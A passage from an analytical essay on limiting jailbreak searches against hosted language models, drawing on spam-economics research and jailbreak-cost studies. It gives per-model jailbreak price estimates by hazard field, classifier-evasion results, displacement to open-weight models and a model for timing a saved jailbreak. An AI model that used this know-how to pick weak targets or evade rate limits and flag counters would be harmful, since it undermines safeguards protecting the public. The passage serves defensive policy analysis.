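| Daily limit | Messages per complaint | Messages per account | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.0017 cents |
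| 10 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 0.0020 cents |
| 100 | 500 | 700 | 0.0029 cents |

Cutting the daily limit by 90% raises the spammer's cost by only 18%, because each account sends fewer messages a day but lasts much longer. Doubling the complaint rate raises the cost by 71%, which would take it above 0.0025 cents, the lowest price Goodman and Rounthwaite had seen a spammer charge.

The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak search, where a lower daily limit on requests mostly makes the attacker wait.

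Daily limits matter more when there was no limit before and accounts are hard to get. One spammer used 343 stolen identities to send almost a billion messages through the internet provider EarthLink, which did not limit how many messages customers could send. EarthLink employees spent 20 to 30 hours a week trying to stop him. With a limit of 100 messages a day per account, 343 accounts could have sent at most 34,300 a day, and a billion would have taken about 80 years.

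Goodman and Rounthwaite recommend charging customers mainly at the start. If customers solve a CAPTCHA for every 100 messages, but only for the first 1,000, a spammer pays about 0.012 cents per message. Requiring CAPTCHAs indefinitely would raise that only to 0.02 cents. A legitimate customer who eventually sends 10,000 messages pays 0.002 cents per message, a sixth of the spammer's cost, because the spammer keeps losing accounts and starting again. This supports restricting new model accounts more tightly than established ones.

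Limits per account are still standard advice for mail services. Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, recommends setting them by default, partly because criminals often send spam with a customer's stolen password. A limit of 200 messages a day doesn't affect a customer who normally sends ten, but it stops a thief from sending 50,000 from the same account. A spending or usage limit on an API key could similarly protect the owner if the key is stolen.

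Some internet providers also restricted port 25, which mail servers use to pass messages to one another, so that customers' computers couldn't deliver spam directly. Goodman and Rounthwaite point out that spammers on those networks could still send from a webmail service, though they don't measure how many did. Laurie and Clayton describe an earlier case in which other networks blocked the spammers' own machines, so the spammers relayed their mail through strangers' badly configured computers and later used viruses to take computers over.

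### Pressure on banks

Most spam advertises something for sale, and the seller must be able to take card payments. Around 2010, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in one large sample of spam. Sellers could easily replace almost everything else they needed. A new web address cost a dollar or less in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. But a new merchant account took days or weeks to open and came with substantial fees.

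Owners of counterfeited brands placed orders with the shops to find out which bank accounts received the money, then complained to the card networks. In nearly every case, the account was out of use within a month. Sellers adapted by opening accounts at other banks, and some kept several open at once in case they lost one. But each replacement took time and money. Late in 2011, a series of complaints by a large software company left many sellers of pirated programs struggling to take payments at all.

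A model provider might look for something that attackers would find similarly hard to replace. For the resellers described in the previous section, that could be a steady way to collect money from customers. Disrupting payments would do little against someone who wants a jailbreak for private use.

### Headroom on a language model

Laurie and Clayton suggested that anyone planning to use proof of work elsewhere should repeat their calculation. The same calculation can also be applied to limits on language models by comparing the number of requests in an attack with the number legitimate customers send. The table assumes a chat customer who sends 20 messages a day and a programmer whose coding agent makes 2,000 calls. Both customer figures are invented, but the attack figures come from the experiments and campaigns in earlier sections.

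| Use the limit must stop | Requests | Headroom over the chat customer | Headroom over the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's busiest day, all accounts together | 3 million | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| The same day, average per account | 860 | 43 | 0.4 |
| Best-of-N, 10,000 attempts at one question | 10,000 | 500 | 5 |
| Best-of-N, 100 attempts | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Typical successful rewording attack on GPT-5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

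A headroom below 1 means the customer sends more requests than the attacker, so any limit that stops the attack also stops the customer. The headroom is comfortable only in the top row, and there the provider has to recognize that thousands of accounts belong together. The Best-of-N figures assume the attacker makes all the attempts in one day. If the attacker spreads 10,000 attempts over 100 days, the headroom over the coding agent drops from 5 to 0.05.

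A provider could set separate limits for people who chat and customers who run agents. The chat limit could then block the longer searches while leaving room for normal use, but attackers could sign up as developers. At Anthropic's limit of 4,000 requests a minute, the hypothetical coding agent could get through a whole day's calls in 30 seconds.

Length caps have the same difficulty. The many-shot prompts in the 2024 experiments reached about 70,000 tokens, while a 200-page contract at 500 tokens a page has 100,000 tokens. A cap low enough to block the longest of those prompts would also block the contract. The headroom, which is the attack's length divided by the contract's, is about 0.7.

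Counting only flagged requests improves the ratio, as it did for Gardner-Stephen. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of ordinary requests, a customer who sends 20 requests a day gets 0.4 flags a day on average. The hypothetical search described earlier got 400, for a headroom of 1,000. But someone whose questions resemble an attack, such as a student of password security, might have 26% of them flagged, or about five out of 20. The five-call rewording attack gets at most four flags, so the student looks more suspicious than the attacker.

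A flag counter therefore burdens heavy users much less than a rate limit does, but it burdens people with unusual interests much more. A delay after each flag, like Liu and Camp's penalty, would suit these people better than a ban, though an attacker who triggers only four flags would also lose just a few minutes.

### Volume and single answers

Spammers need to send enormous numbers of messages because so few lead to a sale. At one sale per 33,000 messages, a computer limited to 250 messages a day makes a sale about once every four months. A limit that stops 99% of a spammer's messages also removes about 99% of the income, and recipients are better off even if the other 1% gets through. But an attacker who needs only one answer from a language model fully succeeds even if the first 99 attempts fail and the hundredth works.

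The price of each attempt also matters much less for jailbreaking than for spam. Spam would have become unprofitable for most senders at 0.1 cents a message, but the hypothetical jailbreak search cost only $20 at 2 cents a request. Customers of a paid programming interface already pay for their requests. A price high enough to deter someone who wants one dangerous answer would make ordinary use of a model unaffordable.

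Spam also annoys the people who receive it, and some of them complain. Goodman and Rounthwaite's calculation depends on one recipient in 1,000 doing so, and a spammer who reaches a million people can't avoid complaints. But only the attacker sees the answer to a jailbreak, so nobody outside the provider can report the account, and the provider has to rely on its own classifier and staff.

Greylisting worked because spammers lost little by giving up on any one recipient. An attacker who wants help with one poison has much more reason to retry, wait or learn a new method. Spammers more closely resemble customers who need many answers, such as companies copying a model or fraudsters who want a different message for every victim. A fraudster who sends everyone the same message needs the model to write it only once.

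## Where attackers go when one model becomes expensive

Spammers who found one mail server too much trouble moved on to the next address on their list. Similarly, an attacker on a language model can switch to a competitor's model, download a model and run it privately, or save a jailbreak for a later release. A limit's effect depends on how good those alternatives are.

### The next best option

Let G be what an attacker expects to gain from this provider's model and C what the attack costs. Let G′ and C′ be the gain and cost of the best alternative. The attacker stays as long as

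G − C > G′ − C′

The provider can therefore raise the attacker's cost by up to

(G − C) − (G′ − C′)

before the attacker leaves. Any increase beyond that costs the attacker nothing, because the attacker has gone elsewhere. Giving up is also an alternative, with a gain and a cost of zero, so G′ − C′ is never negative.

Three invented attackers show how much the gap between a model and an attacker's next best option can vary. A fraudster spends $200 a month having the model write a different message for every victim, which brings in $5,000. A weaker model would cost $300 a month and bring in $4,700. A curious amateur values the answer to a forbidden chemistry question at $30, and the evening's effort of getting it at $10. Another model would take $35 worth of effort for an answer worth $25, so the amateur would do better to give up. A committed group values the model's help at $1 million and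 expects to spend $5,000 to get it. A downloaded model would cost $20,000 to set up, and its help would be worth $600,000.

| Attacker | Net gain here | Best alternative | Net gain there | Cost increase before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster (per month) | $4,800 | Weaker model | $4,400 | $400 |
| Amateur | $20 | Giving up | $0 | $20 |
| Committed group | $995,000 | Downloaded model | $580,000 | $415,000 |

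A limit that adds $100 to everyone's costs stops the amateur, slightly reduces the fraudster's profit and makes no practical difference to the group. A limit that adds $1,000 drives the fraudster to the weaker model, but leaves the fraudster only $400 a month worse off. The group keeps paying because its alternative is much worse. If a new release made the downloaded model's help worth the full $1 million, the group's gap would shrink to $15,000.

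### Displacement in other kinds of crime

When a town puts cameras in one parking lot, car thieves may move to the next one. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as cameras, better locks and street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, for instance to nearby streets, other times of day or other targets. They found such displacement in 26% of the observations, while in 27% crime also fell where the measure didn't apply. They also analyzed 13 evaluations more closely and found that when crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

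Displacement was therefore far from complete, but the review may understate how common it is. Evaluators mostly look for displaced crime nearby, so they miss a burglar who starts working in another city. Moving is also harder for a burglar, who has to learn new streets, than for someone using a language model, who may only have to open another website. Spillover occurs partly because offenders don't know exactly where a new measure applies, but an attacker can find out in a minute whether another company's model has the same limit.

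Payment fraud is a closer comparison, because thieves with stolen card details can change methods without leaving home. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, which made it much harder to use a copied card in a shop. According to the card industry's figures, fraud losses in British shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £98 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses on purchases by phone, mail and internet, where the chip gives no protection, rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Losses abroad, where many shops still read only the magnetic stripe, rose from about £93 million to £230 million. Total losses rose from about £505 million to £610 million, then fell to £341 million by 2011.

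The United States switched to chips a decade later. The Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The increase was larger than the decrease, but some of it would have happened without the chips because people were buying more online every year. The totals don't show how much of the increase was fraud displaced from in-person purchases.

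Police actions against "booter" services, which rent out the means to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic, provide evidence from a market that exists entirely online. *Booting the Booters* (Collier and colleagues, 2019) found that seizing 15 booter sites in December 2018 reduced attacks for about ten weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, after a median of one day. The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. After a second wave, every seized site returned and the number of attacks barely changed.

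Displacement seems to be more complete when a close substitute is available. Booter customers could get the same service from a site with a slightly different address, so the disruption lasted only weeks. Jailbreakers are more like these customers than like burglars. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, asserts in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. That is a plausible guess, and the organizations that copy models already switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Amateurs are less certain to try other models.

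### What a jailbreak costs on each model

If attackers do look for the cheapest model to attack, the difference in cost between models matters. In the FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak on four companies' leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreak variants. A program chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

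The researchers tested the variants on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five fields. They first tried every variant on eight goals per field. Variants that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 more goals, and those that again succeeded on half went on to the full set of 72. A variant counted as universal in a field if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set. Automated graders judged the answers. Compared with human labels, they counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

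From these results, the researchers estimated what an attacker would have to spend on requests to find one universal jailbreak:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |
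| Biology | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The estimates assume an attacker who tries variants one at a time, screens each with a few requests, and tests only the promising ones thoroughly. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of a request. K₁ is the number of requests in the quick screen (8), K₂ is the number needed to confirm that a variant is reliable (103), and s is the share of variants that pass the screen. V is the number of variants and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try V/W variants on average for each one that passes. R raises the estimate when the successful variants are near copies of one another, because near copies give the attacker fewer separate chances than different ideas would.

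In an invented example, each request costs five cents, 10% of variants pass the screen, and one in 20 passes both tests. The attacker tries 20 variants at an average of 17.5 requests each, for a total of 350 requests. This costs $17.50, or $35 if R is 2. Without the screen, every variant would need 103 requests, and the search would cost $206 with R at 2. In the real estimates, skipping the screen makes the search about five to eleven times as expensive on Grok and Gemini.

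The report's summary gives lower average costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures divide the total spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which was 63 on Grok for about $3,700 and 18 on Gemini for about $5,000. The averages count every near copy separately and include jailbreaks that work in any of the five fields. The table is a better guide to the cost of finding one that works in a particular field, such as chemistry.

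The two methods can even reverse the order of the fields by price. The announcement calls cyberattacks Grok's weakest field and puts the price of a jailbreak there at $24, but the table puts it at $206, the highest of Grok's four vulnerable fields. The most likely reason is that many of the successful variants were near copies or only just reliable enough. The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every field tested, but no variant was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

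The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for cases where no variant worked. If none of n variants succeeds, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n, and the formula converts that rate into a cost. The bound is the same for every such model and field, and even for an attacker who skips the screen, so it works better as a rough threshold than as a measurement of any one model. It applies only if a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the ranking of the models didn't.

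An expert would need far fewer attempts than random search. Of the 500 variants the experienced tester put together, 385 (77%) were universal in at least one field on Grok and 231 (46%) on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random search. Someone with that skill could expect to succeed on Grok with the first or second variant, before a limit on attempts could stop them. The tester found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

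### What the prices leave out

The formula includes the cost of requests but not of banned accounts. In the opening round, the random search sent each model 40,000 harmful requests (1,000 variants on 40 goals). If a provider flagged all of them and closed each account after five flags, the search would use up 8,000 accounts. At 26 cents each for a US phone check, the accounts would cost $2,080 and add about $33 to Grok's average of $58 per jailbreak. At $15 each, they would cost $120,000 and add about $1,900. A strict counter combined with accounts that are hard to replace could therefore make a weak model much more expensive to jailbreak, but only for attackers who search at random.

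Timm and colleagues also excluded methods that repeatedly query the live target and adapt the attack. They considered these methods too expensive to run on so many goals, but acknowledged that they can work especially well on the best-defended models. One such method is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on safety classifiers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran it against the classifiers the company was using to protect Claude. A single run produced 135 prefixes that could be added to a harmful question. On three Claude models released before Fable 5, questions prefixed this way got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time.

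Breaking the strongest models with these methods may therefore cost more or less than $14,200. But such a search triggers many flags, so a velocity counter is more useful to a provider whose model already resists the common attacks.

Newer results suggest a smaller difference between companies, although they measure something different, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports rates from November 2026 of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public competition the same month, the rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 333 attempts to succeed once on Terra and nine on Nemotron. A single success is much easier than a universal jailbreak,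 so these rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices.

### Weaker providers

Suppose an attacker finds chemistry answers from Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 equally useful. The attacker can pay $102 for a jailbreak on Grok, so it makes no difference whether a jailbreak on Claude costs $14,200 or $142,000. If Grok's developer caught up with Anthropic, the cheapest jailbreak would cost $307, on Gemini. The price would rise above $14,200 only if Google caught up as well. Among hosted models of similar quality, extra spending on safeguards helps the public most at the provider whose safeguards are weakest.

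Biology is the exception, since no variant was universal in that field on any of the four models. When the researchers sent the biology goals without a jailbreak, all four services blocked more than 80% of the requests before the model answered. Gemini blocked fewer than 3% of the chemistry requests at that stage and none of those on explosives. Google evidently could screen requests but did so mainly for biology. GPT-5.6 Sol also blocked few chemistry requests before answering, yet it resisted every variant, so early blocking isn't the only way to resist them.

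An attacker can also move to a less protected subject on the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Across companies, jailbreak times varied from about 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who wants to cause harm and doesn't much care how could switch subjects as well as models, but switching subjects doesn't help someone who needs one particular answer.

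*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that defenses already exist for every weakness the tests found, and that other developers use them in their products. It therefore seems possible to stop attackers from simply switching between the large hosted models. If the providers all adopted a shared minimum of defenses, the fraudster in the earlier example would have a worse alternative, and the original provider's limit would reduce his or her profit more.

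### Open-weight models

A shared minimum among hosted services has much less effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer of a hosted model can see who is using it and for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. Someone who runs a downloaded copy avoids the developer's limits and oversight, and can also remove the model's training to refuse.

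Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated on December 3, 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

Open-weight models' safeguards are weak once an attacker stops asking directly. FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but that one short, reusable technique raised compliance to as much as 99.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, tests open-weight models locally without any safety classifier, because a motivated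 attacker could run them that way.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined an earlier version, Kimi K3, in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. It was also well behind the US models at turning software flaws into working attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards did not block any of this work.

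An attacker who moves to an open-weight model accepts weaker help in return for privacy and unlimited attempts. Large models also need expensive graphics cards, which the attacker has to buy or rent. That expense may deter amateurs, but it is minor for a committed group. Against attackers who can afford the hardware, limits on hosted models mostly protect abilities that open models haven't yet matched. If open models stay three months behind, those limits protect a given ability for only about that long.

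When an attacker moves elsewhere, the provider's investigators also can no longer see what the attacker is doing. If the investigators are good at recognizing dangerous customers, slowing or watching a suspicious account may do more good than closing it. That only makes sense if the safeguards hold while they investigate, because the attacker is still using the stronger model.

### What an attacker loses by staying

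Getting past a strong model's safeguards doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when jailbroken. Harmful answers are hard to check, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions on subjects such as math and biology, then jailbroke them and compared their answers with known solutions. On math, all eight jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

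*The Jailbreak Tax* reports that the loss of accuracy in jailbroken models' answers depended heavily on the method. Many-shot jailbreaking barely reduced accuracy, while attacks in which a second model rewrites the request could reduce it by more than 90%. These rewriting attacks are also the ones that have succeeded within a handful of calls, so some of those quick successes may have produced poor answers. More capable models did not lose less accuracy, which is reassuring for defenders, but this may no longer be true.

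Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise the question in a code, which the weaker models often couldn't decipher. Boundary Point Jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

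The two studies used different attacks and models, so both may be right about what they tested. The later one is the better guide to current models, though it covers only one company's models and most of its jailbreaks don't get past the classifiers now in use. The performance losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

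Jailbreaks that added more text to the question generally made the answers worse, with a correlation of 0.69, so a length cap tends to block the jailbreaks that would have given the attacker the worst answers. An attacker who switches from one of these to a shorter one that works may get better answers than before.

These losses can be compared very roughly with the loss from moving to an open-weight model. On four of the five question sets, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few percentage points of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, without a jailbreak. Anthropic released the two models less than three months apart, so a typical jailbreak set the attacker back about as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag. For agents, the 40% loss is similar to the gap between Kimi K3's 17 steps and the leading models' 28.5, although the tasks were quite different.

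An attacker with an ordinary jailbreak has little reason to put up with bans and delays on a hosted model when an open model would be about as useful. The best hosted models are still worth the trouble for attackers whose jailbreaks preserve nearly all of the model's ability. A limit is therefore likely to drive away less skilled attackers and leave the provider with a smaller but more capable group.

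### Saving a jailbreak for later

Those more capable attackers may also wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* proposes a simple model of an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and must decide when to use it. Waiting increases the risk that the provider will fix the weakness first, but a later language model would give more valuable help.

Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months it takes for models' capabilities to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today, so the expected value of waiting t months, compared with using it now, is

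2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

t = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should act at once. The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on the evaluation group METR's figure for how quickly the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling.

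| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

If attackers are saving jailbreaks for later, a provider's record of recent attacks makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. The essay judges that some well-funded groups probably are saving them, but offers no direct evidence. Its formula also produces implausible results at the extremes. The essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years. Under the formula, a jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for almost seven years, by which time the attacker's plans and the models might have changed completely.

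The model fits the committed group better than the fraudster, who would lose income every month while waiting. It also assumes that an attacker uses the jailbreak only once. Someone who can use it quietly now and still use it later gives up much less by starting early.

How long jailbreaks last varies widely between developers. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tester's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, though in every other field at least as many worked on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. Davies describes two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, but breaking the later one took more than seven hours.

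Rate limits and velocity counters can do little against a saved jailbreak, because the attacker has already finished searching and may need only a few requests. A length cap introduced with the new model could immediately block a long jailbreak. The attacker would then have to shorten it, and might trigger flags while testing the shorter version.

A counter can also help before the attacker decides to wait. If it leads investigators to the jailbreak while the attacker is still testing it, the jailbreak's half-life gets shorter. With τ at 4.3 months, waiting stops being worthwhile once the half-life falls below about three months. A rational attacker would then use the jailbreak immediately, on the less capable model.
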